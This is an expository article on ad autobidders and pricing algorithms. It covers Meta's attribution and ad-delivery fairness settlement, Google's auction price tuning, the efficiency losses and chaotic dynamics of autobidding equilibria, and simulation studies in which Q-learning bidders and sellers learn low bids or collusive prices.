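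In 2025 Meta began offering advertisers a setting called Incremental Attribution, which targets conversions that its model estimates would not have happened without the ad. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta trained the model on data from thousands of past campaigns, so advertisers can use the setting without their own control group. Jon Loomer's *New Incremental Attribution Details* adds that the setting is available for sales, leads and engagement campaigns that maximise the number of website conversions.

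In Meta's own tests, incremental conversions improved by an average of more than 20%, according to Jon Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting*. There is little independent evidence. Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend* examined client accounts from April 2025, but it was not a randomised experiment. Because the statistical methods performed so badly on Facebook's data, an advertiser would be wise to run its own lift test before relying on the setting. However, Meta's model has an advantage over those methods because it learned from earlier campaigns.

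Google's Smart Bidding Exploration has a different aim, since the gain that Google advertises for it is in recorded conversions, not incremental ones.

A crude proxy may still be better than bidding by hand. The conventional autobidder in the Yahoo test produced extra actions, though fewer than it could have. An employee who judges keywords by recorded sales would make the same mistake as the software, and couldn't set a separate bid for each auction. The proxy is also much less misleading for an unknown firm, because few people would buy from it without seeing an ad. This is a reasonable defence, but none of these experiments compared autobidding with manual bidding, so we can't use them to estimate the advantage.

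### Who sees the ad

Even an autobidder that counted only incremental results could have side effects, because a conversion target doesn't limit who sees an ad. This matters most in ads for jobs, housing and credit, where US law forbids discrimination.

Price differences alone can make an ad's audience uneven. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women than men saw it, because competition from other advertisers had made young women more expensive to reach. If an autobidder will pay up to $6 per thousand views, and views by men cost $5 while views by women cost $8, it will show the ad only to men, even though nobody told it to consider gender.

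Predictions can have the same effect. Meta's auction multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adds a score for ad quality. If the estimate is lower for one group, the ad will lose more auctions for that group. To separate this from the advertiser's own targeting, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pairs of ads with identical settings. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit them as the first to use this method to show that the platform's algorithms skewed delivery by gender and race.

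In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over its housing ads, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied in part on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The two sides settled within days, so the allegation never went to trial. Meta paid the act's maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using one of its audience tools for housing ads, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

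The system compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it, weighted by how many ads they usually see. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but 60% of an ad's views go to women, the "variance" is 10%, the share of views that would have to move to restore the balance. The system then raises or lowers bids for different users to close the gap. The settlement requires a variance of at most 10% by gender for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race for 81% of them. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system's launch for housing ads and a plan to extend it to job and credit ads.

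Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of ads in North Carolina. The ads were not for housing, but the researchers labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% every time without the system and below 10% every time with it. Gender was already fairly balanced in most pairs. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads may look closer to the goal than they were. But the system did change delivery. For one hair-product ad, it cut the share of views going to Black users from 60–65% to about 43–44%.

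But ads with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the hair-product ad when it was on. That ad's variance stayed above 10% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad. Meta had extended the system to those categories voluntarily, so the settlement's targets didn't apply to them.

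The settlement's measure is itself a weak proxy. It counts views rather than people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives each ad above the minimum size equal weight, whether a thousand or a million people see it. Imana and colleagues calculated that, in a sample of US political ads, leaving out the largest 19%, as the race target allows, would exempt 79% of all views. They had no evidence that Meta did this.

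Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) adds that the system does not protect against discrimination on other grounds, such as disability or national origin. The official reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, used figures supplied by Meta and created synthetic data where it lacked necessary detail. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

The skew here came from the objective, which had no term for a balanced audience. It would have occurred even with accurate predictions and a neutral instruction from the advertiser. Adding a term for balance doesn't have to cost as much as Meta's version did. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

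### The platform's own interest

Blake and colleagues observe that ad platforms, publishers and analytics consultants all gain when advertisers increase their budgets. A platform that also runs the autobidder and counts the conversions benefits unusually directly. If the autobidder spends up to a target of $10 per conversion, the platform earns $10 for each conversion it records, whether or not the ad caused it. The platform can increase this revenue without cheating by using a generous rule for crediting sales to ads.

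The platform also controls the auction. In 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had used exclusive distribution agreements to illegally maintain a monopoly in search text ads, the written ads that appear with search results (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). AdExchanger's *Noteworthy Nuggets From The 286-Page Search Antitrust Ruling Against Google* quotes the finding that Google raised prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions". The only apparent constraints were bad publicity and complaints from advertisers.

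The government had alleged this before the ruling. The Justice Department's trial slides quote a Google executive, Jerry Dischler, agreeing that the company had "pricing knobs or tunings" that could affect search ad prices. His testimony establishes only that Google could influence those prices. The court concluded that Google had used the knobs to raise them, mainly to increase its revenue. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* describes this finding and the court's view that Google tried to make the increases hard to notice.

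The court did not find that Google's autobidders worked against the advertisers using them. According to AdExchanger's *The DOJ Wins Its Search Antitrust Case Against Google*, the court also rejected the claim that Google had a monopoly over search advertising as a whole, and did not hold it liable for its conduct with Search Ads 360, a tool for managing search campaigns.

Raising prices for autobidders can reduce a platform's revenue. The earlier campaign, with a target of $10 per sale, could buy 100 sales at $5 each and more at $15, so it bought 200 sales for $2,000. If the platform raises all prices by 10%, the autobidder can buy only about 169 sales before the average cost reaches $10, and spending falls to about $1,690. The platform earns less unless the advertiser raises its target. If the target rises to $11, the campaign buys 200 sales again and spends $2,200.

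The advertiser would struggle to identify the cause. Its report shows an average cost of $10 both before and after the price rise, and weaker demand or a new competitor could equally explain the drop in sales. Here the objective may be exactly what the advertiser wants, but the platform controls the information needed to judge the result.

In September 2025 the court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, which should make price rises easier to recognise. The court did not require Google to give advertisers detailed data on individual searches, so they still can't check most of what an autobidder buys for them.

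## What happens when many advertisers use autobidders

Most of the examples so far gave one autobidder a fixed list of prices. In a real auction, those prices come from rival bids, and many of the rivals use autobidders too. Ad slots can then go to advertisers that value them less, because each autobidder spends as much as its limits allow. This reduces the total value the auction creates. Separately, bidders that learn by trial and error can stop competing hard and bid far below what the slots are worth, which mostly moves money from the platform to the advertisers.

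### How two autobidders can waste half the value

Suppose a platform sells two ad slots in separate second-price auctions.

| | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Advertiser 1 | $100 | $1 |
| Value to Advertiser 2 | $0 | $100 |

Each advertiser tells its autobidder to win as much value as possible while spending at most $1 per dollar of value. Total value is highest, at $200, when Advertiser 1 gets slot A and Advertiser 2 gets slot B.

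But suppose Advertiser 1's autobidder multiplies its values by 150, while Advertiser 2's autobidder bids its values unchanged. Advertiser 1 then bids $15,000 for A and $150 for B, and wins both. A costs nothing because nobody else wants it, and B costs $100. Advertiser 1 gets $101 of value for $100, which is within its limit, but the total value is now only $101.

Neither autobidder can improve on this by changing its own bids. Advertiser 1 already has both slots. Advertiser 2 could win B only by bidding more than $150, and it would then pay $150 for a slot worth $100, which breaks its limit.

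A value maximiser pays $100 for a slot worth $1 because getting slot A for free leaves it with $100 that it may spend and has no other use for. A profit maximiser would never do this. The same flaw made the firm with the $10 target buy $15 sales, but here another advertiser also loses out.

The price of anarchy is the best achievable total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. In this example the ratio is 200/101, or about 1.98, and it approaches 2 as B's value to Advertiser 1 approaches zero.

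There is also a good equilibrium. If Advertiser 1 bids its values and Advertiser 2 bids $150 for B, each gets the slot it values at $100, and Advertiser 2 pays $1. But simple pacing would not stay at this equilibrium. Advertiser 1 pays nothing for A, so its autobidder keeps raising its multiplier. This raises its bid for B, which sets the price Advertiser 2 pays. Once that price passes $100, Advertiser 2's autobidder has to cut its bids, and Advertiser 1 eventually takes B. Capping Advertiser 1's bids at $90 would prevent this.

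Compared with the good equilibrium, Advertiser 1's profit falls from $100 to $1 and Advertiser 2's from $99 to $0, while the platform's revenue rises from $1 to $100. But the platform does not always gain from misallocation. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that when every advertiser's limit binds, revenue equals the total value won, so each dollar of lost value reduces revenue by a dollar.

### Why the loss stops at half

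In a second-price auction, an autobidder with only a return-on-spend constraint has no reason to bid below value. If a slot goes to the wrong advertiser, the one that values it most has therefore bid at least its full value, and the winner pays at least that much. So the best possible value is at most the value actually won plus total payments. The limits keep total payments at or below the value won, which gives

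best possible value ≤ value won + payments ≤ 2 × value won.

In the example, $101 of value plus $100 of payments just covers the $200 that was possible.

The guarantee depends on the auction format and on whether autobidders can use different multipliers in different auctions. These are the worst-case ratios when advertisers have return-on-spend constraints but no budgets.

| Format | One multiplier for all auctions | Free choice of bids |
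|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 2 | One multiplier is already optimal |
| First-price | 1 | 2 |
| Generalised second-price | 2 | No limit |

Budgets can raise the ratio. Aggarwal and colleagues report that in first-price auctions with both kinds of limit, it can be as high as the number of bidders. It returns to 2 if no advertiser values a single ad slot at more than its whole budget.

Shopping results are harder to analyse because one retailer can win several slots on the same page with different products. In *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that an equilibrium always exists if each advertiser uses a single multiplier, and that the price of anarchy is again exactly 2. This holds for generalised second-price auctions, where an advertiser's own ads don't set each other's prices, and for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, where each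 advertiser pays for the value the others lose because of its presence.

The two payment rules can produce very different revenue from the same bids. In an example by Dütting and colleagues, one advertiser bids $10 and $8 for its two ads, a rival bids $15 and $6, and the three slots get clicks in the proportions 1, 0.7 and 0.5. Both auctions choose the same ads, but the advertisers pay a total of $17.20 in the generalised second-price auction and $8.80 in the VCG auction. Autobidders would adjust their bids in response to these prices. In both auctions, the worst equilibrium has at least half the best possible value.

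A platform that can predict advertisers' values well can bring the ratio below 2 by setting a separate minimum price for each advertiser. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, if each minimum is at least 90% of the true value but below it, the ratio falls to at most 1.1. In the example, a $90 minimum for A would leave Advertiser 1 with at most $11 for B, so B would go to Advertiser 2. But with the same kind of minimum on B, the platform would collect $180 of the $200, so most of the gain from fixing the misallocation would go to the platform.

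A worst-case ratio doesn't measure how much value real auctions lose. It also relies on the value that autobidders predict, which includes the full value of sales that would have happened without the ads.

### More flexible bidding can make everyone worse off

The table above shows that in first-price auctions, using a single multiplier guarantees the best total value, but surprisingly, giving autobidders more freedom can halve that value.

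The same two slots show why. In a first-price auction, Advertiser 1's autobidder would need a single multiplier above 100 to win B, and it would then pay more than $10,000 for A. So it wins only A, and Advertiser 2 wins B. If both autobidders raise their bids until they reach their limits, the platform collects $200.

With separate bids, Advertiser 1 can offer one cent for A, where it has no competition, and $100.01 for B. It wins both for $100.02, and Advertiser 2 gets nothing. Total value drops from $200 to $101, and revenue by about half.

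In *Autobidder's Dilemma*, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied the cases in between. They divide the market into slices, such as groups of similar searches, and let an autobidder use a different multiplier in each. Dividing a slice further never improves their measure of how unbalanced the market is, and can worsen it. The guarantee is stronger when each slice contains a good share of the slots that each advertiser values most. Rivals then have slots worth competing for in every slice, which makes it harder for an autobidder to win cheaply in one slice and overbid in another.

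The paper compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, because each advertiser gains from a more flexible autobidder if the others don't change theirs. The analysis assumes that autobidders try to secure the slots they value most before bidding aggressively elsewhere, but earlier experiments by some of the same researchers also found that more flexible bidding could reduce total value.

### Uncertain values

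All of these guarantees assume that an autobidder's value for a slot is correct. In practice, that value is a prediction, and rivals' predictions may contain useful information. If one autobidder predicts that a user is very likely to buy and all the others predict the opposite, the high prediction may well be a mistake. Yet the autobidder that made it will probably win the auction, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

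Banchio, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Autobidding with Interdependent Values*, showed that the guarantee can disappear when advertisers' values are interdependent. In both first-price and second-price auctions, the best possible value can be arbitrarily many times the value in equilibrium. A single multiplier is also no longer the best strategy in a second-price auction, because the runner-up's bid both sets the price and carries information about what the winner has bought.

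The proposed remedy is an auction in which the platform combines everyone's predictions and uses the result to adjust the bids. This restores the bound of 2 and always achieves at least half the value of an ordinary second-price auction, and sometimes far more. But advertisers would have to trust the platform even further, because it would be changing their bids using information they can't see.

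### Bids that never settle

Guarantees about equilibria are useful only if autobidders reach an equilibrium. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows that they may not. With two bidders, there can be two stable outcomes, and the starting multipliers determine which one occurs. With three bidders, the multipliers can cycle forever even though an equilibrium exists.

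*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* gives an example that is simple enough to calculate by hand. Two advertisers compete for two slots in second-price auctions. Each values its preferred slot at $2 and the other slot at $1, and both start with the same multiplier *m*. Each wins its preferred slot and pays the rival's bid, which is *m* dollars. This leaves 2 − *m* dollars unspent, or an overspend if *m* is above 2. Each autobidder then corrects its multiplier by the rule

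next *m* = *m* × exp(*s* × (2 − *m*)),

where *s* determines how strongly it reacts.

If *s* is 0.9 and *m* starts at 1, the multiplier overshoots 2 a few times, then settles there. If *s* is about 1.1, it alternates between 1 and 3. If *s* is 1.5, it goes from 1 to 4.48, then 0.11, 1.85 and 2.32, and never settles into a repeating pattern. An advertiser may pay 11 cents for its slot in one round and $4.48 in another.

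This instability does surprisingly little harm here. Each advertiser always wins the slot it prefers, so total value stays at its maximum of $4 per round, and average revenue is also about $4. A rule that keeps the multiplier at 1 or above would end the chaos, though not the alternation. But in another example in the paper, with a single autobidder and many reserve prices, both value and revenue fall well below their equilibrium levels once the multiplier becomes chaotic.

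Smaller corrections would solve the problem in these examples, but they don't always work. The paper also constructs a market whose autobidders adjust continuously and behave like an electronic circuit known to be chaotic. There, a tiny measurement error grows until long-term forecasts are useless. The market was carefully designed to behave this way, so it doesn't show that real ad auctions are chaotic.

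Aggarwal and colleagues describe proofs that certain pacing algorithms achieve at least half the best possible total value even if their bids never settle. Cycling bids still make prices hard to predict.

### Learning to bid low

In the cases so far, autobidders usually bid too much. Bidders that learn from their own profits can end up bidding far too little.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning bidders competing repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The bidders could choose any of 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each bidder tracked only how well its own bids had paid, not what its rival had done. The study ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each for every auction format.

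In second-price auctions, the bidders settled on 0.95, the competitive result. In first-price auctions, average revenue was three quarters lower, at 0.24, and each bidder's average profit was 0.38 per auction instead of 0.025. No value was lost, because both bidders valued the item equally.

To see how low bids last, suppose both bidders are at 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one tries 0.35, it wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing, so it experiments until it also reaches 0.35, where each earns only 0.325. Both still have a higher estimate of earnings at 0.30, so they eventually drift back to it, and the bids keep moving up and down at a low level.

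A second-price auction lacks this downward pull because the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so a bidder that has outbid its rival gains nothing by lowering its bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. Limiting the bidders to small experiments made little difference. When the researchers started both bidders at a low bid, the second-price bidders went back to competing, but the first-price bidders didn't. Low bids appeared in both formats only when they added an artificial push towards low bids.

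The paper calls the low bids tacit collusion. They don't fit the term's narrower meaning, in which firms keep prices high because they expect to be punished for cutting them. These bidders have no memory of past behavior that they could punish.

The low bids were fairly robust. They were harder to sustain with three bidders, but they returned when the algorithms put more weight on future profits. Adding a third bidder that bid at random pushed most of the learners' bids to 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have been best for the two learners.

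There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 0.24 to real auctions. The two bidders had identical software and fixed, equal values. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also stresses that the result comes from specific versions of Q-learning. More importantly, the bidders maximised profit. An autobidder with a target CPA gains nothing by saving money, so cheap ad slots would lead it to raise its bids and buy more. Low bids are therefore a greater risk with bidders that maximise profit than with the autobidders that platforms usually offer.

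### Telling losers the winning bid

When Google moved its display exchange to first-price auctions, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that this information could restore competition. If a bidding algorithm can see that its rival bid 0.35, it can calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing. It then lowers its estimate of what 0.30 earns and no longer drifts back to that bid. In the simulations, bids rose to about 0.90.

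Disclosure alone is not a dependable remedy, because its effect depends on how the software uses the information. The simulated bidders used it to update their estimates for every possible bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders could instead remember recent bids and react to them, which might make collusion easier. When Zhao and Berman let simulated sellers remember each other's ad bids, the outcome moved slightly closer to full collusion.

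### One agency for rival advertisers

Bids can also fall without any learning if competing advertisers hire the same agency. Suppose a click is worth $5 to one of the agency's clients, $3 to another and $1 to an outsider. In a second-price auction with separate bidders, the first client pays $3. If the agency bids for both clients, it can lower the second client's bid, which would have lost anyway, to $1 or less, and the first client then pays only $1. The same advertiser wins the click in both cases, so the $2 it saves comes entirely from the platform's revenue.

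In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti (2021) looked for this effect in data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They estimated that the average increase in concentration from agency mergers reduced the platform's revenue by about 11%. This is stronger evidence of lower prices in real auctions than the Q-learning simulations provide, but the cause here is that one agency controls the bids of several advertisers.

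*Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* (2023), a later paper by Decarolis, Rovigatti and co-authors, studies learning algorithms. Zhao and Berman cite it as evidence that such bidders settle on lower bids in generalised second-price auctions too. Search engines use this format, which may therefore be closer to a first-price auction in this respect than its name suggests.

### When lower bids lead to lower prices

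Advertisers might eventually pass their savings on to customers, since advertising is a cost of selling. Zhao and Berman studied this by letting sellers learn to set prices and ad bids together.

Their simulated marketplace has two sellers and a page with one sponsored slot above two ordinary listings. Shoppers with high search costs look only at the sponsored slot, and the others consider both products. In each round, each seller's Q-learning algorithm chooses one of 15 prices and one of 10 bids. It bases the choice on both sellers' last prices but only its own last bid. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each share of shoppers with high search costs.

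If every shopper considers both products, ads make no difference and the algorithms raise prices. The average price was 1.70, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47. The profit gain was around 0.8, so the sellers earned most of the extra profit that a monopoly would.

If enough shoppers look only at the sponsored slot, the result reverses. Competitive sellers bid heavily for that slot and pass the cost on to customers, but the learning algorithms settle on lower bids, so prices fall below the competitive level.

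Suppose a sale takes two clicks and both sellers bid 20 cents per click in a first-price auction. Each wins the slot half the time and spends 40 cents on advertising for each sale from it. If both bid 2 cents, each still wins half the time but spends only 4 cents per sale. With lower costs, a seller can earn more by cutting its price and attracting shoppers who would otherwise buy elsewhere.

Even a perfect cartel would behave this way, bidding almost nothing and then choosing the price that maximises joint profit. Zhao and Berman prove that this cartel price is below the competitive price whenever the share of impatient shoppers exceeds some threshold. They expect learning algorithms to end up between the two prices, so that prices would fall for other algorithms as well, but they assume this last step and don't prove it.

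Customers lose when search costs are low and gain when search costs are high. Sellers gain in both cases, although their profit gain is only 0.3 to 0.4 in the range where customers benefit. The platform loses ad revenue, but its commission on the additional sales can more than make up for the loss.

The platform could also respond by raising its commission or setting a minimum bid. In simulations where 80% of shoppers looked only at the sponsored slot, a higher commission increased the platform's profit, and customers and sellers were still better off than under competition with the same commission. A minimum bid worked badly because once it reached the level the algorithms were already bidding, the algorithms learned to bid below it, and the platform had to fill the slot for free.

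### What the Amazon data add

To look for this pattern in a real market, Zhao and Berman tracked 2,382 popular search terms on Amazon from April 2024 to April 2025, recording the first page of results every three hours. They estimated daily sales from Amazon's bestseller ranks, and search costs from how sales changed as products moved up or down the page. They grouped the search terms by search costs and by the estimated share of sellers using algorithms. Their regression gives these average prices.

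| | Low algorithm use | High algorithm use |
|---|---|---|
| Low search costs | $30.45 | $32.95 |
| High search costs | $93.81 | $73.90 |

Products in markets with more algorithm use were about $20 cheaper where search costs were high and $2.50 more expensive where search costs were low, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the two effects was $22.41, and it grew to $26.83 when the researchers compared search terms within the same product category. Both gaps were statistically significant.

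This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence that algorithms caused the lower prices. Zhao and Berman acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. Products in the high-search-cost markets cost two to three times as much as those in the other markets, so the products clearly differ, and controlling for broad categories may not remove the differences that matter. Zhao and Berman also infer algorithm use from price correlations rather than observe it directly.

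The regression also compares prices but doesn't test whether ad bids were lower, so it can't confirm that savings on advertising explain the pattern. The researchers don't observe what prices would have been under competition, so the cheaper products could still be selling above the competitive price.

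## Learned collusion among pricing algorithms

When every simulated shopper compared both products, Zhao and Berman's pricing algorithms reached a profit gain of about 80%. High profits like these can come from collusion, but they don't prove it, because algorithms can also end up with high prices by learning badly.

Economists define collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, in which a seller that cuts its price loses more from its rivals' response than it gained from the cut. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, take this definition from Joseph Harrington. Collusion is tacit when the sellers don't communicate. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, 2025) shows that naive collusion, which has no threat of punishment, isn't an equilibrium unless the high price is already the best choice in a single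 round. A "grim trigger" strategy, in which both sellers charge the high price until one cuts and then compete permanently, can be an equilibrium.

High prices sustained by the threat of punishment are easy to confuse with high prices that persist because algorithms have failed to learn to compete. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that learning algorithms restricted output, which raises prices, and called this collusion. But Calvano and colleagues point out that the effect was even larger when the algorithms had no memory and ignored future profits, so punishment can't have been the cause. A firm would probably replace software that misses easy profits, but if punishment keeps prices high, no seller has a reason to change.

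### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of estimates, with a row for each situation and a column for each price. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit from charging price *a* in situation *s* and choosing the most profitable prices afterwards. Later profits are discounted by a factor δ per round, so if δ is 0.95, a dollar earned next round counts as 95 cents this round.

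Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm finds the row for the current situation, such as the prices both sellers charged last round.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes it tries a random price.
3. It records its profit π and the new situation *s*′.
4. It corrects the one entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × (highest *Q* in row *s*′)].

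The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest round. Suppose α is 0.15, the old estimate is 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best entry in the next row is 5.20. The term in square brackets is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

Each row corresponds to a pair of past prices, so the best entry can be a high price after two high prices and a low price after a rival's cut. This pattern punishes price cuts, even though the equation contains no instruction to do so. If one seller's table has this pattern, the other seller earns little in the round after it cuts its price. Step 4 then feeds those low profits into that seller's estimate for cutting.

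A single Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best strategy under fairly mild conditions. With two learners, this guarantee no longer applies, because each one's best price depends on the other's strategy, which changes as it learns. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) offer what they believe is the first convergence result for several Q-learners in repeated games. Most of the evidence on learned collusion still comes from simulations.

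### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit and set their prices at the same time. Each sells

quantity = exp(4 × (2 − own price)) / [exp(4 × (2 − own price)) + exp(4 × (2 − rival's price)) + 1].

The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller. Each seller earns 0.223 per round at the competitive price of about 1.47, and 0.337 at the monopoly price of about 1.92.

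The algorithms choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and keep only the last round's prices in memory. Each algorithm's table therefore covers 225 situations, with 15 possible prices in each, for a total of 3,375 entries. Both algorithms start by pricing at random and experiment less over time. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the chance of a random price is 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million.

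The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which experimentation fades, with a discount factor of 0.95. They treated a session as settled once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, taking about 850,000 rounds on average at the middle of the parameter range and from 400,000 to several million elsewhere.

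The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the combination, and 85% in the closely examined setting. The pricing patterns that produced these high profits varied a lot. In that setting, the two sellers charged the same steady price in only 28% of sessions and different steady prices in another 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly between two levels.

About half of these sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, where neither algorithm could have earned more against the other's final strategy. Across all sessions, the algorithms' profits were on average only 0.2% below what the best possible reply would have earned.

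In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original program from Fortran into Python and got the same 70–90% profit gains, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. But the replication used the original market and algorithms, so it can't show whether they resemble real ones.

### Why a price cut doesn't pay

As in the opening example with two sellers, undercutting is profitable for a single round. When both sellers charge the monopoly price, the most profitable cut for either one is to about 1.66. The seller that cuts earns 0.41 that round, and its rival earns 0.20.

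If both then charge the competitive price for good, the seller that cut has gained 0.074 once and loses 0.115 in every later round. The losses outweigh the gain if

0.115 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.074,

which is true when δ is above about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 40%.

At a discount factor of 0.95, permanent punishment would cost almost thirty times as much as the price cut gained. Even one round at the competitive price would cost 0.109, more than the 0.074 gained from the cut. A short price war is therefore enough to deter a cut, and the algorithms did learn short ones.

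### The forced price cut

To see what kept prices high, the researchers let a session settle, then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. Afterwards both algorithms followed their learned strategies. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm that cut first lost money overall.

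When both algorithms settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. If one seller was then forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. This punishment is milder than the one in the calculation above, since 1.54 is still above the competitive price, but it reduced the discounted profits of the seller that was forced to cut by 3–4%.

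After small forced price cuts, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. A disturbance that dies out could also make prices fall and recover, but it wouldn't easily explain this further drop. The algorithm that had made the forced cut also kept its price low in the next round, although its rival's last price was high, which makes sense if it had learned that a low price usually follows a cut. Across settings, harsher punishment had a correlation of 0.76 with higher profit gains.

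None of the algorithms learned a grim trigger. Both sellers experimented constantly during training, so under that strategy one random price cut would have trapped them at low prices for a long time. They instead learned to recover, and in 92% of sessions prices returned to their usual level from every possible starting pair of prices.

### Less patience, less memory and more sellers

The high prices largely disappeared when punishment was impossible or didn't matter to the sellers, as we would expect if punishment supports them. Algorithms with no memory, which can't respond to a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the threshold, the profit gain fell to 16%. Simply rounding the competitive price up to the next allowed price would give about 12%.

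The profit gain rose slightly when the discount factor was even lower, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower discount factor makes the algorithm overwrite old estimates too quickly. Still, these tests are strong evidence for punishment, because mistakes like those in the 2008 study should have kept prices high here too.

The researchers also changed the market in other ways.

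| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Demand that varies at random | 70–80% |
| 100 allowed prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

The profit gain falls with more sellers partly because of the learning method. The table grew to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, but the algorithms experimented no more than before. More experimentation raised the profit gain with three sellers to nearly 75%.

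Random entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Fewer than 10% of sessions with random entry and exit ended in equilibrium, and a sizable share of price cuts were profitable.

### Was it really collusion?

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that these results give no immediate reason for alarm. They question whether the algorithms had learned to collude.

The analysis uses a simplified market with only two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price, so that it could cover every possible pair of strategies. Some pairs of algorithms learned "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a seller charges the monopoly price if both sellers charged the same price last round, and the competitive price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the competitive price for one round as punishment and then return to the monopoly price.

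In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs settled on this strategy, 2% on a grim trigger and 4% on always charging the competitive price. The other 53% didn't reach any equilibrium. Both sellers still charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing in this version occurred without a collusive equilibrium. The claim that Q-learners "systematically" learn to collude is therefore too strong.

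Den Boer and colleagues also show that a price war after a forced cut doesn't prove collusion. Suppose two sellers each charge the low price only after a round in which Seller 1 alone charged it. If Seller 1 is forced to cut its price once, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high price, and Seller 1 loses money. But Seller 1 never responds to a cut by Seller 2, so Seller 2 could undercut it forever.

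This example is correct, but it probably doesn't describe most of the original sessions. Seller 2 is giving up about 8% of the profit it could earn, whereas the average shortfall in the original study was at most 1.2% at any setting. About half of the sessions ended in equilibrium, with prices far above the competitive level and an average profit gain of 85%. Undercutting would have raised a seller's profit in the short run, so only the rival's later response can have made it unprofitable. These sessions therefore meet the economists' definition. The rest came close to equilibrium, but the case for calling them collusive is weaker.

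### Profits that arrive too late

The second objection is that the algorithms take too long to learn to collude. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 rounds adds less than 0.1% to the total value of its profits. The algorithms needed at least 400,000 rounds to settle, so at that discount factor the profits from collusion are worth almost nothing.

The algorithms price at random in all but about one of those first 165 rounds. They still earn roughly a quarter more than the competitive profit, but only because most of the 15 allowed prices are above the competitive price. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that random pricing would earn 22% less than the competitive profit if the allowed prices were centred on the competitive price.

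A discount factor of 0.95 is very low if rounds are short. If each round lasts a minute, 850,000 rounds take about 19 months, and most firms care about profits 19 months away. But the researchers found that a more realistic discount factor doesn't make collusion more likely. In the two-price version, the share of collusive equilibria fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, even with more experimentation.

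A firm could leave the discount factor at 0.95 in its software while giving more weight to future profits in its own planning. It would eventually profit from the collusion, but only after months of pricing largely at random. The objection is therefore convincing for an algorithm that starts learning in a live market.
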